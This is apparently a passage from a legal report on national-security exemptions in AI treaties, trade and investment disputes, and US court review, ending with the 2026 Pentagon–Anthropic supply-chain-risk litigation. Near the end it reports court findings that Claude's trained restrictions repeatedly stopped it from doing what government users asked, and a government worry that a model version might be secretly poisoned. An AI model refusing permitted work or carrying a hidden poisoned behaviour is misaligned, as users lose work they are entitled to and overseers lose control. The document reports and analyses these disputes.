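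Korff wanted more than the removal of the exemption. He read a 2022 EU Court of Justice judgment on airline passenger data as ruling out AI whose decisions people cannot understand or challenge. He expected the Strasbourg Court to interpret the right to an effective remedy the same way. If it did, an army could not use an unexplainable model to decide whom to detain, whatever exemptions the AI treaties contained. But this was a prediction, and such a ruling would cover only decisions that significantly affect people's rights, so a lab could still use an unexplainable model to write code.

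Korff also called for continuous audits by independent experts, with the results open to outside scientists and no exception for national security or commercial secrets. The Strasbourg Court has asked for less: in *Big Brother Watch* it accepted that states often cannot disclose how a surveillance system works, and relied on independent bodies that can see secret material. Governments are much more likely to accept that arrangement for military AI than the openness Korff proposed.

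### A treaty not yet in force

The exemptions in the Framework Convention have no legal effect yet because the treaty is not in force. Albania became its 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Other signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel. The EU ratified it on 15 May, and no other signatory had done so by late October.

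The treaty takes effect at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU has ratified but is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. The treaty will not bind the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, unless that country also ratifies it.

Even once the treaty is in force, it may add little to what private labs in the EU must already do. On ratifying, the EU declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to companies "through the implementation of" the AI Act, according to the Council of Europe's record of declarations. Other EU law may also help apply the principles, but the declaration creates no separate duties for a model that the AI Act does not cover. Norway made a broader declaration when it signed, promising to apply the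 principles to private companies without tying them to a particular law. If Norway ratifies, it will have to decide how far they apply to a model that is never released outside the company that built it.

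## Can a state be the sole judge of its own security interests under trade and investment treaties?

The Framework Convention on AI is not yet in force, so no judge has interpreted its security exemption. Trade and investment treaties have contained comparable clauses since the 1940s. Governments have often argued that these clauses are self-judging, meaning that a state alone decides whether its security requires a measure. International judges have mostly rejected this argument. How closely they review a government's claim depends on a few words in each treaty. Several governments that lost have continued their measures anyway.

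### "Which it considers necessary"

The most disputed clause is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty on trade in goods that now belongs to the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article XXI(b) leaves a member free to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations:

- The action relates to nuclear materials.
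- It relates to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment.
- The member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Governments disagree about how much the words "which it considers" let a state decide for itself. On the narrowest reading, a state decides only whether its action is necessary. A wider reading also lets it decide what its essential security interests are. The widest also lets it decide whether an emergency exists, so the clause would not limit even a government that called cheap steel an emergency.

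The drafters of the trade rules saw that states could abuse a security exception. In 1947 a Dutch delegate pointed out that several peace treaties were still unsigned, so his country might claim an emergency and build up its farming in breach of the rules. The American delegate replied that an exception for any measure relating to security "would permit anything under the sun".

The American delegation had already argued about this in private. Its War Department representative wanted each country to interpret the exception for itself, outside the treaty's dispute procedures. Others, who feared that some countries would abuse this freedom, won the vote. The first WTO ruling on Article XXI, *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (WTO, 2019), relies on this history.

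### How Russia won while losing the argument

From January 2016, Russia made lorries and trains carrying goods from Ukraine to Kazakhstan enter Russia from Belarus instead of directly from Ukraine. Six months later it banned some of these goods from crossing Russia at all. Ukraine complained that the restrictions broke the GATT's rules on freedom of transit.

Russia barely defended the restrictions and instead argued that once it had invoked Article XXI, the panel (the WTO's first level of adjudication) had no jurisdiction to go further. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the panel could not review Russia's claim.

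The panel rejected both arguments. It reasoned that the three situations in Article XXI(b) exist to limit a state's discretion, and they could not do so if the state also decided whether they had arisen. It then divided the review into four steps:

1. **Was there a war or other emergency?** The panel decides this objectively. An emergency means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences are not enough by themselves.
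2. **Which essential security interests are at stake?** The state generally defines them, but in good faith. It may not relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest, and it must explain the interest well enough to show that it is genuine.
3. **Could the measures protect those interests?** They have to be minimally plausible. A measure fails only if it is so remote from the emergency that nobody could believe the state adopted it for security.
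4. **Were the measures necessary?** The state alone decides.

Russia passed the first step because of the crisis that began in 2014. The UN General Assembly had recognised that the crisis involved armed conflict, and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. The panel considered it irrelevant who was responsible, so Russia could rely on a crisis that its own annexation of Crimea had helped to cause.

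On the second step, Russia offered little more than a "hypothetical question" about unrest and refugees near a country's border. When the panel asked how closely this matched reality, Russia's representative pointed to a passage about Crimea and the fighting in the east in one of Ukraine's own trade reports. The panel called Russia's explanation "minimally satisfactory". It accepted so little detail because the situation was very close to war, and said a state would have to be more specific the further an emergency was from armed conflict.

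Ukraine argued that the 2016 restrictions were retaliation for its trade agreement with the EU. The panel accepted that Russia had imposed them in direct response to it. But the panel considered the agreement part of the same breakdown in relations, so a security motive was still plausible. Without the security exception, Ukraine would have had a prima facie case, enough to win unless Russia rebutted it.

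The panel wrote that invoking security was not "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny". That is true of the first step, where a state can lose on the facts, but the later steps are so lenient that a state involved in an armed conflict will rarely fail them.

### Later panels

The next case arose after Saudi Arabia cut all relations with Qatar in 2017. Qatar complained that Saudi Arabia was letting a pirate broadcaster, beoutQ, steal programmes from the Qatari company beIN. The panel found a prima facie failure to protect Qatari broadcasting rights, according to Slaw's *WTO National Security Exception* (2020). The WTO's agreement on intellectual property copies the wording of Article XXI, and the panel applied the test from the Russian case to it. *Saudi Arabia-IP Rights and the security exception* (2020), a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog,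 notes that the two parties and most of the third parties had accepted that test.

The panel accepted only part of Saudi Arabia's security defence. It allowed Saudi Arabia to stop beIN from bringing a civil action in Saudi courts, according to The National's *WTO rules on TV piracy dispute between Saudi Arabia and Qatar*. A country that has broken off all contact with another can plausibly keep that country's companies out of its courts. But Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirates did not meet even the lenient plausibility test, because prosecutors could have acted without dealing with any Qatari, and the piracy also hurt rights holders from other countries. According to Sanklecha (2020), in *A look at the WTO Panel report in Saudi Arabia*, this was the first time in the trading system's 73 years that a panel had rejected a security defence.

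The United States lost five cases at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. In four of them, brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye, panels ruled against the tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium that it had imposed in 2018. The United States blamed a worldwide glut of metal for weakening its producers. The panels held that the glut was not grave enough to count as an emergency in international relations.

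The fifth case arose after China tightened its control over Hong Kong and the United States required goods made there to carry the mark "China". The panel accepted that the United States had serious concerns about Hong Kong but found that relations had not come close to breaking down.

These rulings made the first step harder to pass than some observers had expected. In 2019 *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, another post on the same blog, suggested that almost any American military operation abroad would count as an emergency, and that the hard part would be connecting it to the tariffs. The panels never reached that question. The post did correctly predict that the United States would ignore a ruling against its tariffs.

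### Two cases at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice, which also decided the Whaling case, has interpreted security clauses with and without self-judging words.

*Nicaragua v United States* (1986) partly concerned a friendship treaty that allowed measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests. The Court noted that the treaty, unlike the GATT, did not include the words "which it considers" before "necessary". It therefore examined for itself whether the trade embargo that the United States had imposed on Nicaragua in May 1985 was necessary. Nicaragua's policies had stayed the same for the previous four years, and Washington had criticised them throughout that time. The Court found no evidence that they had become a security threat that month. The panel in the Russian case later did not rely on the judgment because the friendship treaty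 lacked the disputed words.

*Djibouti v France* (2008) concerned a treaty that let a state refuse to help with a criminal investigation if it "considers" that helping would harm its security or other essential interests. Djibouti had asked for the file on the death of a French judge, and France refused because the file contained material from its intelligence services. The Court held that France had very wide discretion but had to use it in good faith, and it accepted the refusal. It still found a breach, because the treaty also required reasons for any refusal and France had not given them to Djibouti.

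France lost only on its duty under the treaty to give reasons. A treaty can therefore leave the decision to the state and still require the state to explain it, and judges find a missing explanation much easier to deal with than a doubtful security claim.

### Dividing a radio band in India

*Devas v India* shows how a tribunal can deal with a government that acts for several reasons at once, as governments often do. In 2005 Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, agreed to lease the company Devas satellite capacity in the S-band, a range of radio frequencies. A cabinet committee on security cancelled the deal in February 2011, according to IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach* (2018). Three Mauritian shareholders in Devas brought a claim under an investment treaty between India and Mauritius.

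In the *Award on Jurisdiction and Merits* (2016), from a case handled by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the tribunal held that a treaty's security clause is self-judging only if specific words make it so. The clause in that case said the treaty did not limit India's right to take action "directed to the protection of its essential security interests", but it had no such words. It also lacked the word "necessary", so India did not have to show that it had no alternative. The tribunal said it would give India "a wide measure of deference" and placed a heavy burden of proof on the investors.

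The tribunal cited Article XXI of the GATT as an example of a truly self-judging clause, under which a state only has to declare that it considers a measure necessary. Three years later, the panel in the Russian case disagreed with this reading.

India still lost part of the case because of its own explanation. The cabinet committee wanted the spectrum for defence and paramilitary forces, but also for railways, public utilities and "societal needs". One of India's witnesses said societal needs included distance learning, telemedicine and crop forecasting. The tribunal accepted the military uses as essential security and rejected the others.

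It then had to decide how much of the spectrum each purpose accounted for:

| Evidence | Amount |
|---|---|
| Military request up to 2012 | 17.5 MHz |
| Further request up to 2017 | 40 MHz |
| Further request up to 2022 | 50 MHz |
| Total requested | 107.5 MHz |
| Broadcast spectrum allocated to Devas, according to the investors | 60 MHz |

Judging only by their requests, the armed forces could have used all the spectrum Devas had. But in 2014 officials were still discussing whether to auction part of the band, and by the time the government launched the satellite in 2015, it had not allocated the armed forces any specific share, not even the first 17.5 MHz. The tribunal added that governments seldom give their armed forces everything they ask for. By two votes to one, it concluded that a reasonable share for essential security "would not exceed 60%" of the spectrum allocated to the investors.

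India therefore owed compensation for 40% of the value of the investment. The tribunal did not show how it calculated 60%, and it used that percentage for the share of the spectrum, the share of the government's decision and the share of the investment's value. These shares may differ, since some frequencies may be worth more than others. The 60% figure is best seen as a rough judgment about mixed motives.

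The tribunal also held unanimously that India had treated the investors unfairly between July 2010, when its Space Commission backed the cancellation, and February 2011, when the government announced it. A state cannot use a security clause to excuse breaches it committed before invoking the clause.

A second tribunal heard Deutsche Telekom's claim about the same cancelled contract under a different treaty, which protected security measures only "to the extent necessary", according to IISD. The tribunal did not require India to prove that cancelling the deal was the only option, but it still rejected the security defence entirely. The first tribunal had found the same decision 60% justified. The treaties' wording explains much of the difference, though the two tribunals also had different members.

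### Winning and getting compliance

| Case | Who invoked security | Did judges review the claim? | Who won | What the loser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nicaragua v United States*, 1986 | United States | Yes, including necessity | Nicaragua | Rejected the judgment and paid nothing |
| *Djibouti v France*, 2008 | France | Only for good faith | France on security, Djibouti on the missing reasons | Had nothing further to do, as the Court ordered no other remedy |
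| *Devas v India*, 2016 | India | Yes, with deference | Split 60/40 | Was still resisting payment in 2026 |
| *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, 2019 | Russia | Yes, except for necessity | Russia | Had nothing to comply with |
| *Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property*, 2020 | Saudi Arabia | Yes, except for necessity | Split | Appealed, so the ruling never took effect |
| US steel and aluminium tariffs, 2022 | United States | Yes, on whether there was an emergency | The four complainants | Appealed and kept the tariffs |
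| US origin marking, 2022 | United States | Yes, on whether there was an emergency | Hong Kong | Appealed, so the ruling never took effect |

Judges reviewed the security claim in all seven cases, but no state that lost on security had clearly complied. The sample is small and includes three disputes with the same powerful country, so it does not prove that such rulings never work. Some governments may avoid weak security claims because they expect to lose, and those cases never reach a judge.

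India's resistance shows how a state can delay enforcement of even a final award. The tribunal set damages at $111 million in 2020, and the investors went to foreign courts to collect (*Investment awards vs sovereign immunity*, 2026). In April 2026 the High Court of Australia held that India had not given up its immunity merely by ratifying the New York Convention, the treaty on enforcing arbitral awards (Clifford Chance, *Australian High Court confirms mere ratification of New York Convention insufficient*, 2026). An English court reached the same conclusion in June in a case about €195 million (Bar and Bench, *UK Court of Appeal rejects Devas investors’ plea*), and neither ruling depended on the security clause.

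A losing government can avoid a ruling more easily at the WTO, because an appeal now suspends the ruling indefinitely. A panel's report takes effect only when the members adopt it, and they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of its members. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void".

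Saudi Arabia appealed in July 2020, when nobody was available to hear the case (antidumping.vn, *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures*, 2020). Qatar ended the dispute in 2022, after the two countries had restored relations. The United States appealed the steel and labelling rulings in January 2023. It still appeals rulings this way in ordinary trade cases, and *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) describes its February 2026 appeal of a ruling against its clean energy subsidies.

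### The American proposal to end review

In March 2026 the United States proposed that WTO members formally reinterpret the security exceptions. Each state would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether an emergency or other required circumstance existed. If a state invoked a security exception, a panel "would not review that invocation" and would only record it. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* reproduces the proposal.

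None of the four steps in the Russian case would remain under the proposal. It closely resembles the one that the American delegation rejected in 1947, although the United States has long argued that the adopted clause already has this meaning. In the Saudi case, for example, the U.S. Trade Representative's *Third Party Submission of the United States of America* (2019) called the exception self-judging.

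The main American argument is that litigation over security is futile, because no government will withdraw a measure that it thinks its security requires. The compliance record partly supports this, but the United States helped create that record by blocking the Appellate Body and then appealing to it. A ruling can also be useful even if the losing government doesn't comply. The steel panels publicly found that a glut of metal was not an emergency, and other governments can cite that finding when they retaliate or negotiate.

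Naidu objects that a fully self-judging clause would create a "zone of immunity" for countries with enough geopolitical weight to present industrial policy as security. Every member could invoke the clause, but a small country that did so would be much more exposed to retaliation.

An American proposal from December 2024, under President Biden, would also have ended review of the security claim. But a country that lost trade could still have brought a non-violation complaint, which seeks compensation for lost benefits without alleging that anyone broke a rule. A government that invoked security might therefore at least have had to compensate the countries it harmed. It is unclear whether the Trump administration supports the proposal.

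### What would carry over to AI

Neither the Framework Convention nor the AI Act contains the phrase "which it considers". Under the reasoning in *Devas*, the Convention's exemption for activities "related to" national security therefore does not make the state the sole judge, and another party could argue that an activity has no real connection with security. But the Convention leaves states to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, so there may be no tribunal to hear the argument.

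A future AI treaty could adopt the graduated review from the Russian case. A government fighting a war might withhold information about a military model with a brief explanation, while one citing general competition with a rival would have to be more specific. The treaty could also copy the duty in *Djibouti v France* to give reasons for each refusal. Even this modest duty would make states disclose that they were relying on the exemption, which the AI Act does not require them to do.

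*Devas* is harder to apply to AI because a tribunal can divide a radio band, or at least its value, but cannot put 60% of a model under safety rules. It could instead divide the model's uses, which the "insofar" test in the Convention's explanatory report would allow. Under the AI Act, a system sold for 60% military and 40% civilian use would have to comply, because its purpose is not exclusively military.

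Trade clauses also usually excuse a breach after someone has complained of one. Activity excluded from the scope of the AI instruments cannot breach them, so a government never has to justify it under those instruments.

The contrast between exceptions and exclusions is less sharp than the labels suggest. The *Devas* tribunal held that it had no jurisdiction over the part of India's decision that protected essential security, which came close to treating the clause as an exclusion. The panel in the Russian case likewise considered the exception before deciding whether Russia had broken any rule. Review was possible in both cases because someone with a right to complain knew about the measure and had a tribunal to go to. Ukraine could see its lorries being turned back and Devas knew it had lost its contract, but outsiders get no such signal from a secret model.

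Trade and investment treaties also protect different interests than AI safety laws do. Suppose the EU brought a WTO complaint about the American order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from Mythos 5. If the order broke a trade rule, the United States would invoke the WTO services agreement's security exception, which resembles Article XXI. A panel following the steel rulings would probably not accept technological rivalry alone as an emergency, although the United States might argue that the order concerned supplies to a military establishment. But even a complete victory for the EU would only restore access to the model, without requiring anyone to test it or supervise how Anthropic used it.

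An investment treaty could discourage supervision. If a government closed a foreign-owned lab partly for security and partly to help a domestic competitor, the owners could rely on *Devas* to claim compensation for the second part. A government that expected such a claim would have good reason to keep its security measures narrow and record why it took them, but it might also hesitate to act against a dangerous lab.

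## How far do US courts examine national security claims?

US courts have no single test for security claims like the one the WTO panel set out in the Russian case. How closely judges examine a claim depends on what the plaintiff asks them to do. They rarely make the government reveal a secret or replace an official's view of who is dangerous with their own. They are more willing to ask whether a statute allowed the measure and whether the government heard the other side. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in 2026 raised most of these questions, and two federal courts reached largely opposite results.

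### Evidence that stays secret

In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians on board sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it under the state secrets privilege.

The head of a department must personally consider the matter and then formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. If the party seeking the evidence badly needs it, the judge will examine the privilege claim more closely, but no amount of need overrides a valid claim. If the circumstances make the danger clear enough, the judge should not read the document, even in private.

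The Supreme Court upheld the claim in *Reynolds* without reading the report. The report, which the Air Force declassified decades later, was mostly about engine failure and poor maintenance and contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case and lost in 2005.

The state secrets privilege can cover facts that are widely known. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a Polish criminal investigation about his treatment at a secret prison in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had found in 2014 that the CIA held him there. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court still let the government refuse to confirm the prison's location, because confirmation from insiders could damage the trust of foreign intelligence services.

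The state secrets privilege can also protect private companies. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim by men who said Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, had helped the CIA fly them to places where they were tortured. Jeppesen was the defendant, but the government intervened and claimed the privilege. Someone harmed by a secret military model could lose a claim against its developer in the same way.

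### Judgments about who is a risk

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a naval base in Washington State that serviced nuclear-armed submarines. The Navy refused him a security clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking, then dismissed him because the job required one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board hearing his appeal could not examine whether the refusal was justified. The board could check only matters such as whether the job really needed a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures.

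In *Egan*, the Supreme Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a security clearance, and that granting one means predicting how someone will behave, which outsiders are badly placed to do. The Court accepted that Congress could provide otherwise. Government lawyers have since cited the case in many disputes unrelated to clearances.

The ruling applies to decisions about which labs may do classified work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If the Pentagon had refused, Anthropic probably could have done little to challenge the refusal in court.

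### A duty that nobody can check

US environmental law requires federal agencies to assess the effects of major projects and normally to publish the results. The Navy built weapons stores in Hawaii that could hold nuclear warheads, but it would not say whether it would ever keep any there. Campaigners sued for an environmental impact statement. An appeals court ordered the Navy to write a hypothetical one, which would assess the effects of nuclear storage without confirming it.

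The Supreme Court reversed that order in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). If the Navy was proposing to store nuclear weapons at the site, it still had to assess the risks for its own decision-making, but it did not have to publish the assessment. Because nobody could prove what the Navy was proposing, the Court concluded that the Navy's compliance was "beyond judicial scrutiny".

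The Navy's duty passes only the first of the four tests of supervision. It is still better than a scope exclusion, because officials who take the law seriously will do the assessment. But the outcome depends entirely on their goodwill. Congress could have fixed this by sending the assessment to an independent inspector with a security clearance.

### Hearings and statutory limits

Courts have been firmer about procedure. In 2012, Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four small wind farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon. President Obama ordered it to sell them after a review by CFIUS, the committee of officials that examines foreign investments for security risks. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, so Ralls argued instead that nobody had told it the reasons.

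In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the government had to show Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but could withhold classified evidence. The ruling did not entitle Ralls to keep its wind farms, and the two sides settled in 2015.

The same court applied this principle again on 18 August 2026, in a case about the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies". As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes it, the ruling required the Pentagon to notify Hesai, disclose the unclassified material and accept a written reply before listing the company, unless it could show a particular need for urgency. But the judges left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon reconsidered. This kind of hearing helps a company mainly when the government has made a mistake that the company can correct.

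Statutory limits can matter more than a court's scrutiny of the security claim itself. In February 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources v. Trump*, about tariffs that the president had imposed under a 1977 law on national emergencies. The law lets him "regulate" imports, and he had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. The Court held by 6 votes to 3 that the law does not authorise tariffs. It could reach that result without deciding whether the emergencies were real.

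President Trump announced new tariffs under another statute the same day. A government that loses under one statute can often try a second, and this was decisive in the Anthropic litigation.

### TikTok, between the two

In 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The government feared that China could collect data on TikTok's 170 million American users and influence what they saw. TikTok argued that the law violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

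The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* in January 2025, but it examined the government's security claim rather than simply accepting it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and asked whether the law served an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. It relied on the public record, although the government had also filed classified evidence. It based its decision on concerns about data collection and did not endorse the more troubling argument about what users saw.

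But the Court deferred substantially to the government's predictions. The government had to show only that its fear of China taking TikTok's data was reasonable given ByteDance's obligations under Chinese law, not that China had ever done so. The Court therefore gave the law's purpose real scrutiny but examined the facts fairly lightly. TikTok also faced a statute that Congress had debated, whereas Anthropic faced a decision by one official.

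### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model might choose and attack a target without a person deciding.

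That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new military platform. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet wage autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law had not been written for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Events then moved quickly:

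- **24 February 2026:** Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.
- **26 February:** Amodei publicly refused.
- **27 February:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.
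- **3 March:** Hegseth formally made the designation.
- **9 March:** Anthropic sued in two courts.

Anthropic's challenge needed two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. The statutes look similar but differ in whose conduct they cover and what that person must do. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out the terms of the second.

| | Section 3252, from a 2011 defence law | Section 4713, from a 2018 procurement law |
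|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | The same first two, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| Which court reviewed it | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction |
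| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March. In August she ruled that the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252 were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

A company claiming retaliation must prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government can then defend itself by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

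Much of the evidence came from the government's own documents. A four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, was the only analysis behind the designation. It listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen. Michael was also the Pentagon's negotiator. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

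The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the government's conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was also hard to reconcile with that fear, because it would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. By April the government was also discussing how it could use the company's new Mythos model.

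Judge Lin also examined the technical basis for Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what users ask it. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also test each new version before approving it. The government offered no evidence against this and instead raised the concern that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

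She found three further faults:

- **The definition.** Section 3252 concerns covert acts by an adversary, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly.
- **The procedure.** Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. He asserted that none were available, without discussing any. The risk assessment should also have come from the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary, not from Michael.
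- **The hearing.** Anthropic had no chance to respond first, although it could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access.

The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Judge Lin rejected only one of the company's claims outright, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

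Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the government in the other case, agreed that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security". But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) he argued that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to end a contract, but it explains less well why the president told agencies with no role in defence to stop using Claude.

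### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had signalled a different approach in April, when it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage military procurement during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the three judges at the May hearing questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

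Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority on 25 September. They first considered the word "manipulate", which Anthropic said must mean something hostile because it appears next to words like "sabotage". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, reports that the majority preferred a dictionary meaning, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and read "deny" as declining to allow something. On this reading, a supplier's motives do not matter. The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but reasoned that it controls what Claude will do because it trains Claude to refuse some tasks.

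They found enough evidence that this created a risk. Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad. An Anthropic executive had questioned that use, and press reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic called the dispute a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object.

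The majority disposed of Anthropic's other arguments as follows, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026):

- **No remote access.** Each new version reflects Anthropic's training, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".
- **Less intrusive measures.** Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.
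- **No advance hearing.** Any error was harmless, because Anthropic received the Pentagon's materials on 19 March, replied, and lost its request for reconsideration in June. The need for speed also justified holding the hearing afterwards.
- **Retaliation.** The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it supported AI regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She read the verbs listed in it together and concluded that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between meeting the Secretary's demands and being designated.

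### Why the two courts disagreed

The wording of the two statutes partly explains the difference between the rulings. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. The courts also reviewed different measures. Judge Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott reaching far beyond military work, which a disagreement over two contract terms could hardly justify. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which such a disagreement explains much better.

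The two courts also differed over how much to trust the government. The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon "more deference" because the case involved national security assessments. Judge Lin accepted that she owed deference too, but compared the government's stated reasons with what officials were doing that week. On the question of a hearing, she applied the Hesai ruling and refused to presume that an earlier reply would have made no difference. The D.C. Circuit could consider the later exchange, and treated its failure as proof that an earlier one would have failed too. This reasoning is not quite convincing, because an official is less likely to change his mind after publicly calling his decision final.

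Judge Henderson has the better argument about the statute. Almost every software supplier arranges or controls how its product works, and almost every licence forbids some uses. If that is enough to meet the definition, it excludes hardly any supplier. The only real limits left are the requirements that the action be necessary and that less intrusive measures be unavailable, which the majority also read generously. The majority's best point is that an army needs to know its tools will work, and a model that refuses an order at the wrong moment can do damage however good its maker's motives. But Congress wrote a definition focused on sabotage and spying, and the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without applying that label.

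### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or before the full court. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026) and conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and the California decision. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about.

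Full appeals courts seldom rehear cases. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, though the split vote and the number of companies affected also help Anthropic. Its request for rehearing was still pending in late November.

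Until the D.C. Circuit rules, the designation under section 4713 remains in force and Claude stays out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Judge Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's civilian federal work and its unrelated business with military contractors. Her ruling may not be final either, because the government appealed her provisional order in April and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit rules.

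### Who could sue over supervision that is missing?

Ralls, TikTok and Anthropic sued because the government had acted against them. Each knew about the measure and had lost something because of it. Anthropic could probably have challenged the export-control order of June 2026 too, but chose to comply. An unsupervised lab has no government action to challenge and no reason to complain, so any lawsuit over missing supervision would have to come from outsiders.

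Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have standing, meaning a personal stake in the dispute. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a plaintiff must show three things:

1. a concrete injury that affects the plaintiff in particular and has happened or is imminent
2. that the defendant's conduct caused it
3. that a ruling in the plaintiff's favour would probably remedy it.

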